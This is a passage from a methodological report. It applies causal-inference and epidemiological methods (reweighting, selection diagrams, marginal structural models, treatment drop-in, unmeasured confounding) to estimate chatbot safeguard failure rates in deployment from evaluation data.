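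Evaluators need more information to carry over a failure rate than to carry over an effect. Dahabreh and colleagues explain that for a difference between two treatments, the analyst needs the features that alter the size of the difference, while for the rate under each treatment, the analyst needs every feature that predicts the outcome and differs between the populations. *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Webster-Clark, Filion and Platt, 2024) likewise points out that a result can be valid for another population on one measure and not on another.

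### Reweighting the evaluation

Evaluators can get the same answer by weighting the test messages to resemble the deployed ones. They pool the two datasets and estimate p(x), the chance that a pooled message of kind x came from the evaluation. They then weight each test message by its inverse odds, (1 − p(x)) / p(x), which is the ratio of deployed to test messages of that kind.

If the evaluators pool their 200,000 test messages with 200,000 deployed ones, the pool has 100,000 ordinary test messages and 196,000 ordinary deployed ones, so each ordinary test message gets a weight of 1.96. The pool also has 100,000 sensitive test messages and 4,000 sensitive deployed ones, so each sensitive test message gets a weight of 0.04.

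| Failures per 100,000 test messages | Observed | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unfiltered | 50 | 1.96 | 98 |
| Sensitive, unfiltered | 2,500 | 0.04 | 100 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 25 | 1.96 | 49 |
| Sensitive, filtered | 500 | 0.04 | 20 |

The 2,550 unfiltered failures become 198 and the 525 filtered ones become 69. In general, the estimator is

(1/n₀) Σ [ I(S_i = 1, A_i = a) / e_a(X_i) ] × [ (1 − p̂(X_i)) / p̂(X_i) ] Y_i

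where n₀ is the number of deployed messages in the pool and e_a(x) is the chance that a test message of kind x gets safeguard a. The evaluators set e_a(x) themselves, here to 1/2, but must estimate p(x).

Dahabreh and colleagues recommend dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n₀, which keeps the estimated rate between 0 and 1. In one of their simulations, with a trial of about 200 people inside a group of 2,000, this change cut the variance of the estimated treatment effect from 4.45 to 1.13. The variance was 0.08 with an outcome model and between 0.15 and 0.26 with the doubly robust estimators. Every estimator in the simulation used a correct model, though, which analysts can't count on in practice.

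The weights of 1.96 and 0.04 reduce the effective sample size to about 52% of the actual one, which understates the evaluation's precision. With 100,000 unfiltered test messages, the standard error of the 198 is about 14, the same as it would be with 100,000 unfiltered messages in the deployment's own mix. The evaluation has fewer ordinary messages, so it measures their failure rate less precisely, but its many sensitive messages make up for that. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this because its formula uses only the weights, not where the failures occur.

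Measures of similarity between populations can mislead too. In *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest*, Ling, Jreich and colleagues (2022) compared two breast cancer treatments among 752 patients and carried the result over to 3,109 patients at an earlier stage of treatment. They first calculated a similarity index from 0 to 1, and took their score of 0.81 to mean the groups were similar enough. The chatbot's evaluation and deployment would score 0.80 on the same index, yet the unadjusted failure rate from the evaluation is 13 times too high.

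Ling and colleagues studied patients whose treatments had not been assigned at random, so they multiplied two sets of weights, one to make the treatment groups comparable and one to match the new population. An AI operator could do the same with an older product's logs, but would lose the protection that random assignment gives against unmeasured differences between the groups.

Researchers disagree about whether to fit the weights separately for each treatment group. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, suggest doing so because weighting can enlarge chance differences between the groups. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) advises against it because separate weights may unbalance the groups on features that the target data lack. For the chatbot, one such feature could be the attacker's skill, which evaluators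 may know for their own testers but not for the public. The disagreement matters mostly in small evaluations, because with 100,000 messages in each group, random assignment leaves little imbalance for weighting to enlarge.

### Which features to measure

Evaluators can't measure everything about a message, so they need a way to decide which features matter. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, propose drawing a selection diagram. This is an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus a node S. In the chatbot's diagram, the kind of message and the filter each have an arrow to whether the model fails. The analyst draws an arrow from S to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. An analyst who leaves out one of these arrows is claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both.

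| Difference between evaluation and deployment | S points to | What the evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sensitive messages | Kind of message | Record the kind and reweight |
| Rule for which messages get the filter | Filter | Nothing, if the evaluation randomises the filter |
| Skill of the attackers | Skill | Measure skill and reweight |
| Model version, or behaviour during tests | Failure | Make the evaluation match the deployment |

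A set of features is sufficient if it blocks every path from S to the failure after the analyst deletes the arrows into the filter. Deleting them represents the coin toss, which replaces whatever normally decides who gets the filter. If S points only to the kind of message, recording the kind is enough, because among sensitive messages, for example, the dataset a message came from gives no further information about whether it will fail. If S points directly to the failure, no set of features can block the path. The features must also be ones the safeguard can't change, such as the user's first message. Otherwise the analyst needs a different formula.

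For complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for determining whether the result can be carried over.

The diagram has to come from knowledge of how the populations differ, because the data alone can't supply it. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a Los Angeles trial whose results someone wants to use in New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but the researchers recorded only language proficiency, which tends to rise with age. The same proficiency scores in New York could arise in two ways. If New Yorkers are no older but learn the language sooner, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting.

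Automatic labels cause a similar problem in AI evaluations. Suppose a classifier finds every sensitive message but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. Per 100,000 messages in the deployment, it would flag 980 ordinary messages in addition to the 2,000 that are sensitive. Applying the test failure rates to these labels would give an estimate of about 245 failures without the filter instead of 198. Running the same classifier on the test messages doesn't correct the error, because a flagged message is truly sensitive 99% of the time in the evaluation, where sensitive messages are common, but only 67% of the time in the deployment. The evaluators would do better to check a sample of the deployment's flagged messages by hand and use it to estimate the true share of sensitive messages.

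These tools are still uncommon. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) found 18 eligible articles on building medical prediction models that carry over to new populations. They say practitioners rarely use causal methods such as selection diagrams. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar remark about research into the inner workings of AI models.

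Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe language-model evaluation in the same terms as this report, with the prompt as X, the choice of system as A and the result as Y. For products that send each query to one of several models, they consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough.

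### Inputs that the evaluation never covered

The transport formula needs a failure rate for every kind of message in the deployment. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 messages in the deployment are in Hausa, a West African language, and the evaluation was entirely in English. Without the filter, the other 99,000 messages would produce 97 + 100 = 197 failures. The Hausa messages would add one failure if they failed as often as ordinary English ones, 50 if they failed as often as sensitive ones, and in principle as many as 1,000.

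None of the estimators would reveal this, because their estimates would be the same even if every Hausa message failed. The plain weighted estimator counts no failures for the Hausa messages and gives 197. Dividing by the sum of the weights assigns them the average failure rate of the other messages, which brings the total to 199. An outcome model that ignores language treats them as ordinary messages and gives 198. A doubly robust estimator also gives 198, because the evaluation has no Hausa outcomes to correct the prediction with.

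Dahabreh and colleagues suggest checking that the inverse odds of all the test messages add up to roughly the number of deployed messages. Here the sum would be 99% of that number, which is close enough for an analyst to miss the problem. It is safer to list the kinds of deployed message and count the test messages of each kind.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six language models, all of which gave competent medical answers in English. In Hausa, a frontier model still followed national guidelines, but the kind of models that clinics with few resources could run did not. The study was small, with 128 responses about three medical conditions. The paper also warns about quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If the evaluators tested only the full-precision model, the quantised version in deployment is a different model,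 so consistency fails as well.

One remedy is to narrow the claim. US guidelines now recommend lung screening from age 50 to 80 for people who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years. The trial enrolled only people aged 55 to 74 and required the equivalent of at least 30 years, so Su and colleagues left everyone else out of their target population. The chatbot's evaluators could report 197 failures among the 99,000 English messages and say they have no estimate for messages in other languages.

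AI evaluators can often do better because they can test the missing inputs, while nobody can add patients to a trial that ended years ago. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that fails on at least 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row. If the chatbot passed all 299 tests on a random sample of its Hausa messages, the evaluators could conclude that those messages probably contribute no more than 10 failures per 100,000, instead of up to 1,000.

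### Designing an evaluation that carries over

Evaluators can make all of this easier when they design the tests. They should assign the safeguard at random and record each message's probability of receiving it, especially if that probability varies. They should also record every input the deployed safeguard receives. If a filter uses the account's history, tests from new accounts show only how it treats accounts with no history.

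Both datasets must record the features in the same way. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues tried to carry a breast cancer trial over to patients in a national registry, but 53% of the trial's patients had no recorded result for an important tumour marker, compared with 10% of the registry's. They had to combine "unknown" and "negative" into one category in both datasets. Evaluators also have to choose the features before choosing the test messages, so that the evaluation covers every combination of features found in the deployment.

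The definition of a failure needs the same care. Kaur notes that the measured rate depends on the model, the scoring rule, and how the testers try to provoke failures. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) calls on evaluators to report the whole configuration they tested and to state which claims about deployment the results support.

The most useful results evaluators can publish are the failure rates for each type of input under each safeguard, with the number of tests behind each rate. An operator cannot convert an overall rate of 2.55% to a different mix of messages. With separate rates of 0.1% for ordinary messages and 5% for sensitive ones, an operator whose traffic is 5% sensitive can calculate an unfiltered rate of 345 per 100,000 and update it when the traffic changes.

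The number of tests depends on the question. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₀) / d²

messages, where d is the difference between the two rates and v₁ and v₀ are the variances per message with and without the filter. For the chatbot, this gives:

| Comparison of filtered and unfiltered messages | Messages per group |
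|---|---|
| Overall rate (69 against 198 per 100,000), tested in the deployment's mix | 12,600 |
| The same, with half of the test messages sensitive | 13,800 |
| The same, with one in eight sensitive | 8,600 |
| Sensitive messages only (1% against 5%) | 280 |
| Ordinary messages only (0.05% against 0.1%) | 47,000 |

These figures are approximate because the failures are so few. In the deployment's mix, 12,600 messages would produce about 25 failures without the filter and 9 with it. Including a higher share of sensitive messages than the deployment has makes the evaluation more efficient, until too few ordinary messages remain. An evaluation large enough to show that the filter lowers the overall failure rate might still not show whether it helps with ordinary messages, which account for 49 of the 69 failures that remain with the filter on.

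## What if a safeguard starts partway through a conversation or task?

In the evaluation above, a coin toss determined each message's safeguard before the model replied. In a long conversation or an AI agent's multi-step task, the operator may start a safeguard partway through. For example, the system might switch to a stricter filter once a user begins asking about weapons. The conversation then runs partly without the safeguard and partly with it, but has only one outcome.

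Medical researchers call this treatment drop-in, where a patient starts treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. Boyer and colleagues give the example of predicting patients' risk of death without surgery using records in which some patients later had surgery. Researchers developed the methods below for patients whom doctors follow for years. Applying them to AI relies on an analogy in which a conversation corresponds to a patient and a turn to a clinic visit.

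### A two-turn example

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations of two turns each, all starting without a safeguard. After the first turn, a warning sign appears in 10% of them. The system starts a safeguard in 80% of these flagged conversations and in none of the others. Failures happen only in the second turn. Without the safeguard, 20% of flagged conversations and 1% of the others fail. With the safeguard, 4% of flagged conversations fail.

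| Conversations | Number | Failures in the log | Failures if the safeguard never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Warning sign, safeguard did not start | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Warning sign, safeguard started | 800 | 32 | 160 |
| All | 10,000 | 162 | 290 |

The true failure rate without the safeguard is 2.9%, but the rate in the log is 1.62%. Dropping the 800 conversations in which the safeguard started makes the estimate worse. It falls to 130 / 9,200, or 1.4%, because this removes most of the dangerous conversations and keeps all the harmless ones.

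Weighting solves the problem here. A flagged conversation had a 20% chance of continuing without the safeguard, so each of the 200 that did counts as five. Their 40 failures therefore count as 200, and adding the 90 failures from unflagged conversations gives 290 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 2.9%.

The arithmetic is the same as for the filter log, but the analyst needs different data because the warning sign appears only after the conversation begins. If nothing in the first message predicts the sign, adjusting only for features of that message will still give 1.4%.

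### Five failure rates

If a safeguard can start late, "the failure rate without the safeguard" has more than one meaning. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five quantities that a medical model might predict. Let X₀ be what is known at the start, A₀ the safeguard's status at the start, and A₁, A₂ and so on its status at later turns.

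| | Formula, for cases with features X₀ | Meaning for a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | E[Y] | The operator applies safeguards as it does now |
| E2 | E[Y^(A₀ = 0)] | No safeguard at the start, but one may start later |
| E3 | E[Y^(A₀ = A₁ = … = 0)] | No safeguard at any point |
| E4 | E[Y^(A₀ = 1)] | A safeguard at the start, which may or may not continue |
| E5 | E[Y^(A₀ = A₁ = … = 1)] | A safeguard from start to finish |

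Every conversation in the two-turn example begins without the safeguard, so E1 and E2 are both 1.62%, and the log contains no evidence about E4 or E5. E3 is 2.9%.

An operator who plans no change can use E2, but one deciding whether the product needs the safeguard at all should use E3. Sperrin and colleagues point out that most medical models estimate E1 or E2, although doctors need E3 to decide whom to treat. QRISK3, for example, estimates E2.

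### Why simpler corrections fail

Dropping the patients who later start treatment causes what Sperrin and colleagues call "healthy survivor" bias. Patients who stay untreated for ten years tend to be those whose health didn't get worse, just as conversations in which the safeguard never starts tend to have no warning sign.

The analyst could instead keep every conversation and include the later measurements as predictors. This fails if an earlier treatment changes those measurements. Suppose a new system prompt, in place from the first turn, halves the share of conversations with a warning sign and has no other effect. If no other safeguard starts, then out of 10,000 conversations, the 500 with the sign produce 100 failures and the 9,500 without it produce 95. The failure rate falls from 2.9% to 1.95%. But conversations with the sign still fail 20% of the time and those without it 1% of the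 time, so an analyst who compares only conversations with the same warning-sign status will conclude that the prompt does nothing. The later measurements are also unavailable for predictions made at the start of a conversation.

Researchers can also avoid drop-in in two other ways. They can use records from before the treatment existed, though these may not resemble current practice. An AI operator's old logs would come from an older model and perhaps different users. Researchers can also measure risk over a period so short that few people start treatment, and then extrapolate. For a chatbot, this would mean measuring failures in the first turn and assuming later turns are similar, which is unlikely if users become more persistent as the conversation goes on.

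### Marginal structural models

Sperrin and colleagues recommend a marginal structural model, which predicts the potential outcome from the starting features and the sequence of treatments. It uses later measurements only to calculate the weights, so it can account for why treatment started without hiding the treatment's effect on those measurements.

The analyst first estimates, at each time k, each case's chance of having the treatment status it actually had. One estimate uses everything recorded up to that time, and another uses only the starting features and past treatment. Multiplying the estimates over time gives the stabilised weight for case i:

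sw_i = Π_k Pr(A_k = a_ik | Ā_{k−1}, X₀) / Π_k Pr(A_k = a_ik | Ā_{k−1}, X̄_k)

Here a_ik is the treatment status of case i at time k, Π_k multiplies over all the times, and a bar means the history up to that time. The analyst then fits a weighted model such as

log odds of Y = β₀ + β_X X₀ + Σ_k β_k A_k

and sets every A_k to 0 to predict the risk without treatment at any point.

In the two-turn example, 92% of all conversations continued without the safeguard. The weight for an unsafeguarded conversation is therefore 0.92 / 0.2 = 4.6 if it was flagged and 0.92 / 1 = 0.92 if it was not. The weighted failures are 40 × 4.6 + 90 × 0.92 = 266.8, out of a weighted total of 9,200 conversations. This again gives 2.9%, because flagged conversations still count five times as much as the others. The numerator keeps the weights near 1 on average, and in longer sequences it usually makes them less variable.

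This log still can't show what would happen if every conversation had the safeguard in the second turn, because no unflagged conversation had it. The same model would give a failure rate of 4% with the safeguard and 2.9% without it, which would make the safeguard look harmful.

Exchangeability and positivity now have to hold at every turn. Exchangeability requires that, among conversations with the same history so far, whether the safeguard starts is unrelated to how the conversation would continue without it. Positivity requires that each of these conversations has some chance of continuing without the safeguard, which is harder to satisfy in long tasks. If an agent's task produces ten warning signs and each has an even chance of starting the safeguard, only one such task in 1,024 finishes without it, and none do if every warning sign starts it.

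### How well the models worked

Sperrin and colleagues first tested the method on simulated patients, for whom they could generate outcomes without treatment. Each patient had one risk factor, such as cholesterol, and could receive treatment at two times. Patients with a higher level of the risk factor were more likely to get treatment and to have the bad outcome. Treatment halved the odds of the outcome at each time and, in most versions of the simulation, also lowered the risk factor.

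In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers fitted four models to data from 10,000 patients. One left out treatment, one was fitted only to patients untreated at the start (the "treatment-naive" model), one included treatment at the start as a predictor, and one was a marginal structural model. They checked the predictions on 100,000 simulated patients who never received treatment.

Only the marginal structural model gave the right average risk, both when half of the patients were on treatment at each time and when a fifth were. The other models underestimated the risk, and the model that ignored treatment was the worst. The simpler approach of including treatment at the start worked well only in an imitation of a randomised trial, where no untreated patient started treatment later.

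These errors could change many decisions. Suppose doctors treated everyone whose predicted risk exceeded 40%. In one version with half of the patients on treatment, 29.2% of patients would meet that threshold using the marginal structural model, 2.9% using the model that ignored treatment, and about 15% using the other two. However, the marginal structural model included everything that determined treatment, and an analyst working with real records can't be sure of having all that information.

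The researchers then used the records of 2,974,812 patients in England to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without statins. None had taken statins at the start, but 5.7% started later. The researchers compared a treatment-naive model with a marginal structural model on calibration-in-the-large, which measures how far the average prediction is from the observed risk, in log odds. A perfect score is 0. The treatment-naive model scored 0.110, so the actual odds were about 12% higher than predicted, and the marginal structural model scored 0.003. If doctors offered statins to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, 22.6% of patients would qualify under the first model and 26.2% under the second.

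The 0.003 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated both scores only among patients who never started statins. This subset check has the same selection problem as the 1.4% in the two-turn example.

The weights may also have missed something. The marginal structural model estimated that statins cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%, whereas trials have found a reduction in risk of about 25%. Some patients stopped taking their statins, which the model didn't account for and which could explain part of the gap. But the list of patient characteristics also left out cholesterol and smoking, which doctors may consider when they prescribe statins. If patients who stayed off statins were healthier in these respects, the true untreated risk was higher than the model's estimate. The calibration score wouldn't show this, because it was based on the same healthier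 patients.

### Building the unsafeguarded conversations forward

The g-formula models what happens at each step instead of using weights. In the two-turn example, the analyst estimates how often the warning sign appears, and how often conversations with and without it fail when the safeguard is off. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. For longer sequences, the analyst simulates many cases step by step with the safeguard off throughout.

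*Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* applies this method to 710 Italian men with prostate cancer, of whom 302 had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. The simulation followed about 7,000 patients month by month with no surgery. A risk model that was fitted to the real patients and ignored treatment predicted the spread of cancer in the simulated patients almost as well as a model fitted to the simulated patients.

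The simulation's accuracy depended on the records it was built from. In those records, surgery appeared to cut the rate of death from causes other than prostate cancer by 61%. According to the paper, doctors probably chose healthier men for surgery, in ways the data didn't capture. Without surgery, the simulated patients therefore died more often of other causes, so fewer of them lived long enough for the cancer to spread.

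If a safeguard annoys users and they leave sooner, it may reduce failures partly by shortening conversations. An analyst who simulates the conversations without the safeguard therefore has to model how long users would have stayed, as well as how often the model would have failed.

### Importing the safeguard's effect from an experiment

The methods so far use the same records to estimate the risks and to estimate the treatment's effect or adjust for who received it. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, took the effect from trials instead. They split each person's follow-up at the first statin prescription and assumed that statins lowered the risk by 25% after that date. They then estimated the rest of the model from the records.

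An AI operator could use the result of a randomised evaluation to estimate how many failures there would have been without the safeguard. Suppose the evaluation shows that the safeguard prevents 80% of failures in flagged conversations. The 32 failures in the 800 safeguarded conversations are then the 20% it didn't prevent, so there would have been 32 / 0.2 = 160 without it. Adding the 130 failures in the other conversations gives a total of 290. This method would work even if the operator started the safeguard in every flagged conversation, which would make weighting impossible.

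Sperrin and colleagues, in their 2021 commentary on the statin study, explain that this approach avoids the usual exchangeability and positivity assumptions. The analyst must instead assume that the trial's effect holds in the new population. Xu and colleagues also treated the 25% as exact and gave everyone the same reduction, regardless of how long they took statins.

An error in the imported effect matters more when the treatment is very effective. If the evaluators in the example measured an effect of 90% when it was really 80%, they would correct the 32 failures to 320 and estimate an overall rate of 4.5%. If they measured 70%, they would estimate a rate of about 2.4%. For statins, overstating the effect by ten percentage points would raise the corrected number of events among users by only about 15%.

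Xu and colleagues analysed 1,678,727 people aged 40 to 85, about 14% of whom started statins during the study. Accounting for these statin starts raised the average predicted ten-year risk for 65-year-old men from 17.3% to 18.5%. The share of men above the 10% treatment threshold rose only from 55.6% to 57.1%, and the share of women from 33.5% to 34.8%. The correction changed predictions most for people in their sixties, many of whom were already above the threshold. A similar correction would matter more for an AI safeguard that prevents most failures and usually starts in the riskiest conversations, as in the two-turn example, where it raises the estimated failure rate from 1.62% to 2.9%.

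Such a model is hard to check. Xu and colleagues compared its predictions with estimates of people's survival times without statins, but they calculated those estimates using the same 25% effect. The commentary calls this partly "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because a wrong effect would distort the predictions and the test in the same way. It recommends using the approach alongside methods that estimate the effect from the records.

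Recalculating the risk after treatment has begun can also count the imported effect twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 who starts medication and later has a reading of 130. A model that includes both the drug's full effect and the lower reading counts some of the benefit twice. The paper's solution is to keep using the last reading from before treatment. In records from 4 million people in the UK, this made the predictions consistent over time without making the model worse at ranking people by risk.

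A live monitor of conversations could make the same mistake. When the safeguard starts, the monitor would correctly apply an 80% reduction to a flagged conversation's risk, lowering it from 20% to 4%. If the safeguard then made the warning sign disappear, the monitor might start again from the 1% risk of an unflagged conversation, apply the same reduction, and report 0.2%. Keeping the original flag would prevent this, but it is only correct if the flag would have stayed the same without the safeguard, which is doubtful if the user has changed the subject.

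### Testing predictions when treatment can start at any time

An operator may want to know whether a model accurately predicts failures under a strategy such as "never start the safeguard". Keogh and Van Geloven mention a review of 13 studies on prediction under interventions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed. The method they propose has two steps:

1. Follow each case only for as long as it keeps to the strategy. For "never treated", this means ignoring everything after treatment starts. Statisticians call this artificial censoring, because the data continue but the analyst stops using them.
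2. Weight the cases that remain at each time by the inverse of their chance of having kept to the strategy until then, given their history.

The weight at time t is

Π_{k ≤ t} 1 / Pr(A_k = a_k | Ā_{k−1} = ā_{k−1}, L̄_k)

where a_k is the treatment that the strategy requires at time k and L̄_k is the history of everything that affects both treatment and the outcome. The analyst must estimate these chances in the data used for the test, because doctors there may prescribe differently from those in the data used to build the model.

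The weights have to change over time because a conversation can fail before the safeguard would have started. Suppose 1% of conversations fail in each of two turns, a failure ends the conversation, and there are no warning signs. After the first turn, the operator starts the safeguard in a random half of the conversations that are still running. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 fail in the first turn. Another 4,950 continue without the safeguard, and about 50 of those fail. The subset estimate is 150 / 5,050, or about 3%, but the true rate without the safeguard is about 2%.

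The subset estimate is too high because the subset keeps every first-turn failure but drops half of the conversations that had no failure in the first turn. With weights that change over time, a failure in the first turn counts once and a failure in the second turn counts twice. This gives about 200 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 2%. In the earlier example, the subset estimate was too low because the safeguard started in the dangerous conversations. Real logs can have both problems, so the subset estimate may be too high or too low.

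Keogh and Van Geloven compared their method with the subset approach in 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 people, who could start treatment at any of five visits. For each dataset, they also generated the outcomes that would have occurred if everyone had followed the strategy. They used three main scenarios. In the first, they built the model from data like the test data. In the second, they built it from people with a higher underlying risk, so its predictions were too high. In the third, the model's input for each person contained measurement error.

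The table shows average results for the "never treated" strategy. The observed/expected ratio is the actual risk divided by the average predicted risk, and should be 1. The scaled Brier score measures how much better the predictions are than predicting the average risk for everyone, and a negative score means they are worse.

| Scenario | Measure | True value | Subset | Censoring and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
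| Similar data | Observed/expected | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| | Scaled Brier score | 1.2% | −3.0% | 1.2% |
| Higher risk in the model's data | Observed/expected | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |
| | Scaled Brier score | −5.4% | 1.9% | −5.4% |
| Measurement error | Observed/expected | 1.008 | 1.152 | 1.008 |
| | Scaled Brier score | 0.0% | −5.2% | 0.0% |

The subset approach made the sound model in the first scenario look worse than useless, and made the model that overestimated the risk in the second look almost right. The approach's observed/expected ratios were too high because of early failures, as in the example with no warning signs. The approach was much more accurate for the "always treated" strategy, because people joined or left that subset at the first visit, before any outcomes had occurred.

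### When the assumptions fail

Keogh and Van Geloven also deliberately broke their method's assumptions in eight ways. Across four performance measures and two strategies, censoring and weighting was less biased than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons. In another set of simulations, where treatment and the changing risk factor had stronger effects, it was less biased in 52 of 64.

The method is usually better than the subset approach by these counts, but its errors can still be large. In one of the stronger simulations, the analyst's weights used only what was known at the first visit, and the observed/expected ratio for the "never treated" strategy was 0.11 too low, compared with 0.23 too high for the subset approach. An operator who logs only the opening message of each conversation would be similarly limited.

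In another test, only about 31 of the 3,000 people remained untreated after the last visit. The average observed/expected ratio was still within 0.01 of the truth, but the scaled Brier score was 3.4 percentage points too high, an error larger than the score would have been in the first scenario. The ratio also varied by roughly 0.1 from one simulated dataset to the next. An operator has only one log, so an estimate that is right on average could still be far from the truth.

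Keogh and Van Geloven then applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. They predicted each person's risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with an immediate one.

| | Censoring and weighting | Subset |
|---|---|---|
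| Observed/expected, no transplant | 0.983 | 1.058 |
| Observed/expected, transplant | 1.060 | 1.010 |
| Scaled Brier score, no transplant | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Scaled Brier score, transplant | 12.0% | 0.5% |

The two approaches differ on whether the predictions without a transplant were slightly too high or slightly too low, and differ much more on how useful the predictions were. Nobody knows the true values for these patients, so the case for the weighted results depends on the simulations and on whether the records include the main reasons some patients got a liver sooner.

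Some people also left the list because their health improved, and the researchers needed a second set of weights to account for them. An analyst of conversations would need similar weights for users who leave early. The analyst would also have to log the warning signs in each turn, when the safeguard started and stopped, and when any failure occurred.

Keogh and Van Geloven advise testing only strategies that enough people in the data followed, and suggest that a more practical definition of the strategy may help. For example, if the safeguard starts in almost every flagged conversation, an operator could estimate the failure rate for "start the safeguard no later than two turns after the first warning sign". More of the logged conversations would fit that strategy, and it may be closer to what the operator would do.

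## What goes wrong when safeguards are not assigned at random?

Operators use safeguards on the conversations they expect to go wrong, because human reviewers are expensive and strict filters refuse some legitimate requests. An analyst can correct for this if the log contains whatever the operator used to judge the risk, but often it doesn't. A reviewer may have acted on a hunch, or the company may have deleted account histories for privacy reasons. Voter and colleagues think medical studies often violate exchangeability in the same way, because doctors' decisions depend on things that are hard to measure.

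Suppose half of the chatbot's sensitive messages are malicious and half are benign, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The operator's system uses account history to tell them apart and runs the filter on 99% of the malicious messages and 81% of the benign ones. The log records only that a message was sensitive.

| Sensitive messages, per 100,000 messages of all kinds | Malicious | Benign | Both |
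|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate without the filter | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Failure rate with the filter | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Unfiltered in the log | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Failures among the unfiltered | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Filtered in the log | 990 | 810 | 1,800 |
| Failures among the filtered | 17.8 | 1.6 | 19.4 |

The average failure rates are the same as before, so the true totals are still 198 failures without the filter and 69 with it. But only 10 of the 200 unfiltered sensitive messages are malicious, so the model fails on 1.4% of them instead of 5%. An analyst who adjusts for message type will estimate 98 + 2,000 × 1.4% = 126 failures without the filter, which is 72 too few. With the filter on every message, the estimate is 49 + 2,000 × 1.08% = 71, only two too many. The analyst will conclude that the filter prevents 55 failures when it really prevents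 129.

### Why removing a safeguard is harder to assess than keeping it

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a formula that explains why one estimate is so much worse than the other. They study outcomes that researchers see only for some cases, such as loan defaults, which they see only for approved applicants. For messages of kind x, the true failure rate under a given safeguard setting is

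m(x) + q(x) × δ(x)

Here m(x) is the failure rate among messages that had the setting of interest, and q(x) is the share that had the other setting. The last term, δ(x), is the confounding function, a type of bias function. It is the failure rate the other messages would have had under the setting of interest, minus m(x). Exchangeability means δ(x) is zero.

For sensitive messages without the filter, m is 1.4% and q is 90%. The filtered messages would have failed 5.4% of the time without the filter, so δ is 4 percentage points. The error is 90% of δ, or 3.6 points, which is 72 failures among 2,000 messages. For sensitive messages with the filter, q is 10% and δ is −0.8 points, so the error is fewer than two failures.

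An operator who wants to keep the filter, or extend it to the last 10% of sensitive messages, already has the relevant outcomes for the other 90%. But to predict what would happen if the filter were removed, the operator has to estimate outcomes for those 1,800 messages from the 200 unfiltered ones, which the system rated as relatively safe.

The problem gets worse as the operator gets better at spotting danger. If the system filtered every malicious message and 80% of the benign ones, the unfiltered sensitive messages would all be benign and would fail 1% of the time, compared with 1.09% for the filtered ones. The filter would look slightly harmful, even though it prevents four fifths of the failures.

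### When a fixed rule decides

If a rule sends every sensitive message to the filter, positivity fails, and the log shows only that the total without the filter is between 98 and 2,098. A statistical model that treated sensitive messages like ordinary ones would still give a single estimate of 100, about half the true total. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that when human experts all handle a type of case in the same way, a model likewise has to extrapolate.

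Knowing how the filter works can narrow the range. Suppose the filter can block a reply but not change it, and that it blocked 200 of the 2,000 replies to sensitive messages while 20 failures got through. Without the filter, those 20 failures would still have happened, and the other unblocked replies would still have been harmless. Sensitive messages would therefore have produced between 20 and 220 failures, for a total between 118 and 318.

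Corbin, Sung and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection*, used similar reasoning because laboratories don't test every antibiotic against every organism. For example, they assumed that if an early cephalosporin worked against an organism, later cephalosporins would too. The chatbot's rule works for single replies but may not work for whole conversations, because a user whose request is blocked may rephrase it.

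Analysts can also use records from before the rule existed. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic data based on Dutch cancer care. Patients received proton therapy, a more precise type of radiotherapy, only if a model predicted that it would lower their risk of swallowing problems by more than 10 percentage points. As a result, few of the patients who got the standard photon therapy at the same time were similar to those who got protons.

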